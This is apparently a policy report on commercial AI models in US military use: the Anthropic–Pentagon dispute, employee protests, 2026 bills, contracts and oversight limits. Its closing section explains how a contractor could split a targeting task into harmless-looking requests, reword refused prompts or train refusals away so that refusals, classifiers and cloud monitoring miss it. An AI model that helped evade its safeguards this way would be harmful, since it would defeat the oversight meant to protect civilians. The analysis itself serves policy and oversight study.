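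Military engineers usually guard against tampering through traceability, which means recording every component and step in a system's development. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that commercial models lack this because nobody can fully trace their data or the labour behind them. They quote the Navy's chief information officer, who said such models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". The Pentagon's lawyers later raised a related fear about Claude, though they suspected the developer rather than an outsider.

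Public access to a model creates another risk, because an enemy can look for inputs that fool the model and then try them on the military system built from it. Outsiders can also question a model to extract some of its training data, including personal information that could help them find and target people.

Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models. A lab could achieve much of this separation by building a military model from vetted data, so the security argument supports separating the models more directly than it supports refusing to supply them. But they note that a military-only model would still make errors and could still leak data. They rely mainly on researchers' demonstrations rather than known attacks against military systems, so it is hard to say how large the danger is.

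The usual reply is that if careful labs refuse, less careful ones will supply something worse. There is good evidence for part of this claim, that other companies will step in. Google let its Maven contract expire in March 2019 and Palantir took over the work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, its competitors accepted them.

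There is much less evidence that the replacements are worse. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between Palantir's Maven and what Google would have built. If Khlaaf is right that these weaknesses are common to all foundation models, a careful lab's product would share them. A joint refusal by the leading labs would have more effect than one company's, though open-weight models would still be available. The signatories addressed all companies and also asked states to stop using AI in targeting, which would end state demand for targeting models.

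### Uses described as defensive

OpenAI employees criticised the company's December 2024 partnership with Anduril and questioned whether OpenAI could permanently limit its technology to defensive uses, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Management answered that the collaboration covered only defensive systems. The partnership went ahead, although Anduril also makes armed drones.

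The employees had a good technical reason to ask, since a contractor can repurpose a model by connecting it to different data. OpenAI has since conceded part of the point in its July 2026 principles, which draw no firm line between defence and offence.

Limiting OpenAI's role to voice control in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest raises a similar problem. When the contest opened, a defence official said that the interaction between people and machines would directly affect how lethal the systems were. The contest's later phases include acquiring and engaging targets. OpenAI's component could therefore make a weapon more effective without choosing its targets.

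Taken far enough, this argument would rule out much more than weapons contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that a Google DeepMind researcher feared "the things I've pushed to improve" might now harm people. Those were improvements to a general-purpose product, and the military could still use them elsewhere even if a developer declined to build a counter-drone system.

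Defensive systems also protect identifiable people. If a lab declines to help stop drones, soldiers and civilians under attack may be injured or killed. That is a strong moral reason to help, but outsiders cannot tell how much a language model would help, because OpenAI and Anduril have published no results. A contract that names the forbidden functions is a partial answer to the employees' question, if somebody can check what the contractor does.

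### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a supplier

In April 2026, Google employees argued that the company could not check how its models were used on classified networks. They told their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They concluded that Google could guarantee it had no part in such uses only by refusing all classified work.

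The joint statement bases a similar argument on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but rights groups commonly judge companies by them. They cover harm that a company causes or contributes to, as well as harm linked to its products through a customer or partner.

Under the principles, a company should carry out human rights due diligence before a sale. It should find out who may use the product, what harm could follow and who might suffer it, and then act on the findings. The more severe the possible harm, the more care it should take. A lab selling through Palantir would need to ask which agencies will use its model, for which tasks, and what record they have of unlawful strikes. Before signing, while it can still refuse the deal, it should ask for flow-down clauses, access to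 logs, notice of serious incidents and a right to suspend service.

After a sale, the company should keep tracking what happens. If it has contributed to harm, it should stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy. If the harm is only linked to its product, it should use whatever leverage it has over the customer and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do.

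Suppose an unlawful strike follows from an answer Claude gave inside Palantir's platform. Anthropic might have contributed to the harm if it had tuned the model for targeting or ignored warnings about such use. If Palantir had connected a general model to targeting data without telling Anthropic, Anthropic would more likely be only linked to the harm. In either case, Anthropic would first have to learn about the strike and Claude's part in it, and Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the military cannot tell which strikes involved AI, the developer has little chance of finding out.

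Asking the contractor is one of the few options a developer has left. Anthropic reportedly did so after the Venezuela raid. If Emil Michael's account is right, the Pentagon took offence at a question that a supplier following the Guiding Principles would be expected to ask.

The signatories say that companies which cannot meaningfully prevent or mitigate these risks must not enter into or fulfil such contracts. That is stricter than the Guiding Principles, which do not prohibit military sales as such, but it follows fairly naturally from them when a contract leaves the developer unable to see how its model is used or to act. Cleared staff, logs and classifiers of the kind OpenAI describes would weaken the objection if they worked. However, in remarks posted by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf said that people easily compromise existing guardrails even in benign cases, so she did not expect them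 to hold in complex military operations.

Companies that sell to the military reply that developers who abstain give up influence, because they cannot set conditions or notice misuse without a contract. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI obtained an added clause on domestic surveillance within days of signing its contract, which it could not have done without one.

But Google's contract reportedly gives it no veto over lawful operations, and Anthropic's attempt to keep its conditions led to a ban. The signatories also cite reports that Google and Amazon suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. Suppliers seem to have the most influence when the customer needs them and believes they might leave. The evidence concerns contract wording and does not show that any clause has changed a military operation.

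### Employee protests and their results

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is still the employees' clearest success. In 2018, about 4,000 workers signed a petition and at least 12 resigned. Their protest ended Google's part in one contract worth a few million dollars, but the programme continued.

In the first large letter of 2026, Google and OpenAI employees asked for less than abstention. "We Will Not Be Divided", published in late February, urged both companies to hold to Anthropic's two limits, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. The Next Web put the eventual total at about 800 signatures from Google and 100 from OpenAI.

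OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract anyway. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman then apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The protests probably helped bring about the March amendment, but nobody can separate the employees' effect from the customers'.

The letter to Pichai on 27 April went further by asking Google to refuse all classified work. More than 580 people signed at first, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. Google signed its contract with the Pentagon the same day, according to The Decoder.

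Nolan found several reasons why the employees had less power than in 2018. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and a former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organise. The company could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms.

Some employees in London then turned to a union. In May, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported their demands. They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The Communication Workers Union said 98% of its members at DeepMind backed the bid to unionize, but other employees had no vote.

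Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that talks on voluntary recognition did not satisfy Google DeepMind staff, and that on 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to trigger a ballot. By 1 December, Steinhorn expected a vote soon among about 1,200 employees (*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). A right to refuse would let employees decline work they morally object to, but Google could still assign it to someone else.

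Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who had publicly criticised the Pentagon contract, resigned in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Kirsch told the BBC Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

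Liguori had worked on electricity grids, not on weapons. She helped organise a demonstration in February and stopped work for a time after Google announced the Pentagon contract. She came to think that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, as quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

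## The view that legislatures and treaties should set the limits

People who want legislatures to decide say that no supplier's terms can settle how an army uses AI, because a contract binds only its parties, who can renegotiate or cancel it in private. Likewise, a strike at Google would at most change what Google sells. Pentagon policy has a similar weakness, since the defence secretary can change it without a vote. A statute would apply to models from any lab, and to open-weight models that no lab supervises. It would also tighten every "any lawful use" contract at once by changing what is lawful.

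The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, shows how easily such rules can change. *The NDAA*, a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) for the research group LawAI, reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Emil Michael had told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and should change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He mentioned autonomous mine-seeking in the Strait of Hormuz and an interceptor in space that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Those may be good reasons for a revision, but it could also loosen OpenAI's weapons clause, which relies partly on the directive.

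People on several sides of the dispute accept at least part of this view. The Pentagon argued against Anthropic that elected government should decide, and Congress is part of that government. Amodei complained that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI, which is a reason to change the law. Anthropic supports more regulation, and Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, though those positions concern AI's general risks more than its military use. Faith leaders asked Congress in April to require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

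### What the law already covers

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to take feasible precautions. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules also apply to a strike planned with Claude, but they do not ban a weapon merely because it chooses its own targets.

In 2023, members of Congress from both parties sought a categorical ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions. Congress has not adopted a prohibition, but the defence act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

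The surveillance statutes mostly regulate how the government obtains communications and records from phone and internet companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act generally requires a court order to intercept Americans' communications inside the country for intelligence. The Stored Communications Act stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. Neither clearly covers a data broker that collects location records from phone apps and sells them.

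In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required the government to get a warrant before compelling a phone company to hand over a suspect's location history. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not read the ruling as requiring a warrant for data it bought. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress had therefore known about the problem for years when Amodei raised it in 2026.

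On autonomous weapons, Congress has mainly asked the Pentagon to keep it informed. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the fiscal 2026 act, it must also tell the committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and give its reasons in unclassified form. Basumallik and colleagues want the department to report again if a waiver outlasts the period first announced, because an open-ended waiver could otherwise run for years without further scrutiny.

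The 2026 act also requires a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses. The method is not due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028, by which time the labs will have replaced their current models several times. A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, which could exclude a powerful targeting tool used by a small team.

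### The bills of 2026

Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats began drafting stricter limits during the Anthropic dispute. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or kill with autonomous weapons without human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the weapons limit in writing but could not delegate that power, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026).

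Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also prohibit the use of AI to target nuclear weapons and the development of fully autonomous offensive weapons (Sen. Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use*, 2026). No other lawmaker had joined the bill when she announced it, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill (Defense One, *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's bill, introduced six days later, would also cover semi-autonomous weapons and surveillance systems that use AI.

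In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Any strike meant to kill would need "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop", according to *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Rep. Jacobs's office. The "or" leaves room for an officer to oversee a weapon that picks its own targets, much as Anthropic's wording does. The bill exempts missile defence, which Anthropic also found hard to refuse.

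These bills had little chance of passing alone. The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, is one of the few bills Congress treats as essential, so the sponsors tried to add their limits to it. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with a detailed section on autonomous weapons and military AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the section largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the section as part of the basic text.

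### Inside the Coons–Reed bill

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as Coons and Reed introduced it, would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence" as far as practicable, under rigorous human oversight. Critics who want armies to give up AI targeting would get little from it, because it would prohibit only three things, except where another statute allows them.

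The nuclear prohibition would bar the Pentagon from using AI for the decision to launch. The committee's version also covers detonation but leaves out Gillibrand's ban on nuclear targeting, so a model could still help choose a missile's target if a person decided to fire it.

The surveillance prohibition covers monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems meant to include purchased records. But it exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so a government lawyer could argue that it allows buying and analysing someone's location history, if that is lawful today. The March amendment to OpenAI's contract has nearly the same weakness. The surveillance prohibition is wider than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it protects foreigners in the country.

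The weapons prohibition covers lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard taken from the directive. The bill appears to define the phrase by creating two levels of danger. Level 1 is for weapons that pose little or no risk to people if they fail, and Level 2 is for those that pose more. The bill does not specify what a person must do at either level. The committee's version is more specific. It would require a way for operators to intervene or stop the weapon, a means of manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, which could be especially useful to anyone investigating a bad strike.

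The Coons–Reed review looks weaker than the current one in one respect. As Basumallik and colleagues describe it, the directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three before use. The Coons–Reed bill would assign both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the weapon reached the field. The under secretary, currently Emil Michael, could also waive an updated legal review for more than a year because of a conflict or a "compelling national interest", the circumstances in which the military is most likely to use a new weapon.

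The bill would exempt ten categories of system from the review. Some, such as mines and unguided munitions, have little to do with AI. Another covers operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, not people. This would include many counter-drone systems. A further exemption, for systems "that are not weapon systems", might cover software that recommends targets, although the bill elsewhere requires review of AI capabilities in general.

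The last exception concerns weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The Pentagon could use one if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. A court might strike down the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision without passing a law. If it did so but kept the rest, the secretary would only have to notify the committees. The bill's three prohibitions would still apply to exempt systems.

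A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft called it "misleading" to suggest that the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI. The critic is right about the bills as a whole, although the nuclear ban is fairly firm. The limits on weapons and surveillance depend heavily on terms that the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to interpret.

### Incident reports from large suppliers

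Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand introduced a narrower bill, S. 5601, on 29 September. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described it as a plan for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. It would apply to companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A contractor such as Palantir could therefore be covered because of spending by the lab whose model it uses.

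These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff, control access and protect their models from theft or tampering. They would also report known or suspected security incidents, such as espionage or sabotage, and recertify their information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about anything that posed an acute risk to national security, and the Pentagon would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

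The bill is mainly about protecting models from adversaries, as its full name, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, suggests. A supplier would have to file a report as soon as it suspected that a spy had altered a model's weights to make it misidentify certain vehicles. The duty to report would be much less clear if poor training data caused the same mistake, even if the mistake led to a strike on a bus.

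The two defence bills come closer to covering ordinary failures. The Senate committee's version would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House version would set up a department-wide programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Pentagon would keep these records, and outsiders would see only what it or Congress released.

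### The defence bills after the midterms

The House committee's text relies more on the Pentagon than the Senate's does. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify who authorised, supervised and could end a use of force. It would also create a framework for deploying new AI models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reported.

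The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, by 50 to 46. Democrats supported the AI limits but delayed them by blocking debate, because they objected to military action involving Iran and the size of the budget.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main gap | Latest step reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Restrict nuclear launch, domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | The secretary can waive the weapons limit | Introduced 17 March |
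| Gillibrand's bill | Set similar limits and ban AI nuclear targeting | No co-sponsors when announced | Introduced 2 June |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Write human judgment, testing and incident records into law | Surveillance limits less specific than in rival bills | Failed vote to begin debate, 14 July |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Require human oversight of lethal strikes | Missile defence exempt | Introduced 17 July |
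| House defence bill | Make the Pentagon update its own policy and track AI incidents | Leaves much of the substance to the Pentagon | Passed the House, 22 July |
| S. 5601 | Require security reports from large suppliers | Ordinary errors and misuse in operations | Sent to committee |

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress on 22 October to put "robust guardrails" in the final bill. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress can sit until 3 January 2027, so members who lost their seats in November's midterm elections can still vote on the bill. Any proposal that fails to pass by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

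The Senate does not have to pass its own version first. In 2024, negotiators from the two chambers wrote a final defence bill without a Senate-passed version, and Congress passed it in December. The AI limits could become law this way, but negotiators could also drop them in private, and the public might never learn who asked for their removal.

This record supports the main practical objection to waiting for Congress. The Pentagon and Anthropic went from their first disagreement to a ban in about five months. The lawmakers who responded have had more than five months since March and have not yet passed a limit. A statute can also go out of date, so Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit them. That would help keep the rules current, but it would also give opponents a regular chance to let the limits lapse.

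### Why general AI law often leaves out the military

The EU AI Act, the broadest AI law now in force, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Act describes international law as a better framework for military systems.

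The Act exempts only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Mistral must still document a general-purpose model that it sells to European businesses and, if the model is among the most capable, assess its serious risks. If Helsing built a version of that model into a strike drone, the drone's AI system would fall outside the Act. European regulators could therefore learn a good deal about the base model without examining how it behaved in the weapon. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes national defence.

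A general American law might have a similar gap. In September, senators discussed requiring AI developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, with auditors working for the commerce secretary, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. This requirement could make a model safer before the Pentagon bought it, but it would not determine what the Pentagon did with it afterwards. Trump said existing authorities were adequate, which suggests he would not sign such a law.

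### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to a review conference due in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

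No such treaty is in force. Even a protocol adopted at the conference would not bind any army until six months after twenty states had accepted it.

The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. Many states want to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate the rest. In late 2025 more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution pointing towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

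Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might bind France and Germany, and so affect what Mistral and Helsing could supply to them, without changing the Pentagon's contracts. Because the talks concern weapons, a treaty also might not cover a model that only ranks targets for an officer to approve.

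### Who would enforce a statute

Congress would depend on the Pentagon for most of its information about compliance. Waiver notices can have classified annexes, and members who read an annex cannot discuss its contents in public. A committee might know that a weapon had a waiver but be unable to tell voters what the weapon did.

People harmed by a violation would usually struggle to get into court. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by Amnesty and others to foreign intelligence surveillance because they could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications. Someone whose phone records were bought and run through a military model would have the same difficulty. The Coons–Reed bill would not give such people a right to sue.

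Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that courts can hold the Pentagon to a statute's conditions when someone has standing to sue. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, and other judges may also be reluctant to question an official who invokes a "compelling national interest" to delay a legal review.

Congress can also withhold money. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. The table of contents of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) lists two sections limiting travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering. Cutting a weapons programme would put more pressure on the department, but many members want the weapons. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, up from $225 million the year before.

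Suppliers could tell Congress about violations that it would otherwise miss, since a lab's cleared staff may see a forbidden use before any committee does. S. 5601 would create a reporting route, but the Pentagon would receive the supplier's notice before Congress did, even if the Pentagon itself had broken the limit.

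## What a developer can enforce once its model is inside a contractor's product

Anthropic's two limits and OpenAI's red lines achieve little unless they constrain the person using the model. When a contractor supplies the model to that person, the developer has to rely on the contracts linking the parties and on controls built into or around the model. Both are weak on a classified network. Much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which argued in court that it had no control over Claude once the Pentagon was running it.

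### Who has a contract with whom

In ordinary defence procurement, the Pentagon writes a requirement into its contract with a prime contractor, which writes it into its subcontracts, and a firm that refuses loses the work. The ban on Claude works the same way. Defence vendors and contractors must certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department, according to AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026).

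Anthropic sells to Palantir and Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so Anthropic's usage policy has to bind the Pentagon through Palantir. The Pentagon is the party Anthropic most wants to bind, but it is also the customer whose money pays both companies. A strong flow-down clause would require Palantir to pass the terms on, report any breach it learned of, and suspend a customer that carried on. No lab appears to have published such a clause from a deal with a defence firm, so outsiders can't tell which of these duties any contractor has accepted.

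| How the agency gets the model | Whom the developer has a contract with | What the developer can do about a breach by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the lab | The agency | End the agreement or claim money |
| Inside a contractor's platform | The contractor | Press the contractor to act, or stop supplying it |
| Through a cloud company's own licence | The cloud company | Little, unless the cloud company agreed to pass on the policy |
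| As downloaded open weights | Whoever accepted the licence | Claim a breach of the licence, if it hears of one |

A contract generally binds only the parties to it. If an agency misuses Claude inside Palantir's platform, Anthropic can complain to Palantir, but Palantir may have done everything it promised by passing the policy on. Palantir would then have the claim against the Pentagon, but little reason to pursue it against one of its most important customers. Anthropic could ask for a right to enforce the policy against the agency itself, though the Pentagon would probably see that as another veto.

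Even a lab with a direct contract has limited remedies. When the government breaks a contract, American courts generally award money rather than order it to change its conduct. The lab would also struggle to prove a loss, because the people harmed by unlawful surveillance are not parties to the contract and the Pentagon would have paid the lab what it owed. If the lab instead claimed that the agency had infringed copyright by exceeding its licence, the claim would go, under the federal statute 28 U.S.C. 1498, to a court that can award compensation but cannot stop the use. The same rule covers contractors acting with the government's consent.

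In practice, the developer's main remedy is to end the contract, and the Pentagon tries to protect itself against that too. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes guidance from August 2025 on securing the intellectual property rights the department needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their life. A buyer with rights that broad could keep using a system after its supplier ended the contract.

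The wording of the policies makes a breach harder to prove. The Decoder reported that Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team until June 2025, said the leading labs have no coherent policies on military use and keep their terms deliberately vague. If a policy bans "targeting" without defining it, a contractor can say that its software only sorts reports and so doesn't breach the ban.

An agency may also get access to a developer's model through another company, under that company's terms. In 2024 US Africa Command asked to buy Microsoft cloud services through which it could use OpenAI's tools. The Defense Information Systems Agency approved the purchase, worth less than $15 million, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2024). TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* relays a *Wired* report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon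 used OpenAI's models under Microsoft's licence and outside OpenAI's own policy. If the report is correct, the Pentagon avoided OpenAI's policy without breaking any promise to OpenAI.

### What the released contracts show

In March, when The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific language from its Pentagon contract, a spokesperson sent links to Altman's public statements. The outlet's freedom-of-information lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages on the prototype agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in 2025, and later amendments to them. The government heavily redacted many of the pages. The documents concern direct sales, so they give some idea of what a lab can learn when it sells to the military without a contractor in between.

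The Intercept reported that the labs agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision that allows data to pass in both directions. The labs also had to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their future models might pose. The reason given in the contract passages The Intercept quoted is that the companies "can help DoD gain a better understanding of the risks" and so "avoid strategic surprise".

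A lab with these terms should know a good deal about the kinds of work the military wants from its models, and could hardly claim later that it didn't know they might be used in war. But the lab can't tell from a briefing on the military's needs what an officer typed on a particular day, and a developer whose model is inside another firm's product may not even get the briefing.

The best-known phrase in the records, "minimal refusal rates", comes from an updated version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003. According to Biddle, a separate page signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026 indicates that they agreed to P00003 that day. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the signed version contained the phrase. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to Emil Michael, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. However,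 The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and the government marked none of the released files as drafts.

The signature page does not settle the matter, because a draft and a final amendment can have the same number. The government could settle it by releasing the signed text with that paragraph unredacted.

The answer may matter less than the argument over it suggests, because the labs were already reducing refusals voluntarily. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* points out that OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help plan specific attacks or select targets for strikes, and an army that buys a model for planning will want that changed. By mid-February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their Pentagon work, Axios reported. Anthropic had advertised Claude Gov as refusing less. But the disputed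 phrase would have made reducing refusals a contractual duty, and a lab that later restored a refusal might have been in breach.

Public spending data shows almost none of this. The contract database HigherGov shows that OpenAI's agreement gained a possible extra year, to June 2027, and that its listed potential value rose by one dollar. Those figures don't show that the agreement had expanded to classified networks.

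### Controls in and around the model

Suppose a lab's policy forbids using its model to choose people to attack, and a contractor builds a tool that does so anyway. The tool first uses the model to translate a batch of intercepted messages, then to put the names and places in them into a table. Ordinary database code matches the names to phone locations. The tool then uses the model to score each row from one to ten against a list of criteria, and to write two neutral sentences about each of the twenty highest-scoring rows.

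The model has done four office tasks, and only the contractor's code shows what they were for. The contractor isn't necessarily hiding anything, since engineers often break a large job into small requests because models handle them more reliably.

#### Trained refusals

A developer trains a model to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline and adjusting its parameters until it declines similar ones. The model can respond only to what a request reveals. A public model would probably refuse "Which of these men should we strike first?" but not "Score these rows against the criteria", even if the rows describe the same men.

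Refusals are part of the model's parameters, so unlike the other controls, they still work on a sealed network or on a drone. But the developer does not learn of refusals made there. If Claude repeatedly declined a request in a secure facility, the contractor's engineers would see the refusals as failures and could reword the request until Claude complied. With an open-weight model, they could also train the refusals away.

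#### Classifiers

Classifiers are separate models, usually smaller, that run alongside the main one. Glover (2026) writes in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that OpenAI's classifiers monitor the model and may block some of its actions. A developer can update classifiers without retraining the main model. It can also set them to examine a series of requests, which gives them some chance of detecting a task split across several requests if the pieces arrive together. But a contractor's platform may send many users' requests through one account, and the classifier then cannot identify which pieces belong to the same job unless the platform labels them.

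Rare misuse is hard to find even without splitting. Suppose a network handles a million requests a day, and a hundred of them break the policy. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in fifty would be correct, and someone would have to read them all to find the correct ones.

On a classified network, only people with clearances could do that reading. The developer would also need the customer's permission to install the classifier and each update to it. An edge device may have no room for a second model, and whoever controls the device could remove the classifier.

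#### Cloud hosting

Cloud hosting lets a developer run its classifiers. It can also show the developer which accounts use the model, when, and how heavily, even if the developer never reads a prompt.

However, it matters who controls the cloud. Amazon's cloud also hosted Claude, but Anthropic still could not see how the Pentagon used it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court in California that a third-party contractor manages the government system that holds Claude. The system is "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, and AIChief reports that he said Anthropic loses all access once Claude is inside. OpenAI's cloud restriction therefore helps only to the extent that its contract also gives the company access to the servers, which OpenAI says it does.

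A contractor can also split a task between suppliers. One lab's model might translate the messages and another's might score the rows, so neither host would receive the whole task. The Pentagon made this easier in May by admitting systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others to its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). With edge deployment, no host receives any part of the task.

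#### Cleared staff

People are better able than software to discover that a task has been split up, because they can ask what a tool is for and read the code that joins the pieces. A source told Axios in February that "the whole game" was infrastructure to make sure a deployment is safe, followed by oversight of how the military used it.

A lab's cleared staff see only what the customer shows them. A security clearance does not give them access to every secret programme, and they may be working with the Pentagon's own team while the splitting happens in Palantir's software. They can inspect a drone's software before the drone leaves, but they will not be there when the drone uses it. They also work for the supplier, so they can't replace independent auditors.

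An OpenAI engineer who came across a lawful but alarming use of the model could report it to the company, but the company may be unwilling to intervene. After signing the Pentagon deal, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to use its expertise to design a safe system but did not want to weigh in on specific lawful military actions.

OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group to discuss new capabilities and privacy. Its members would come from the labs, the cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. That list does not include the defence-technology firms, whose engineers write the code that combines the parts of a split task.

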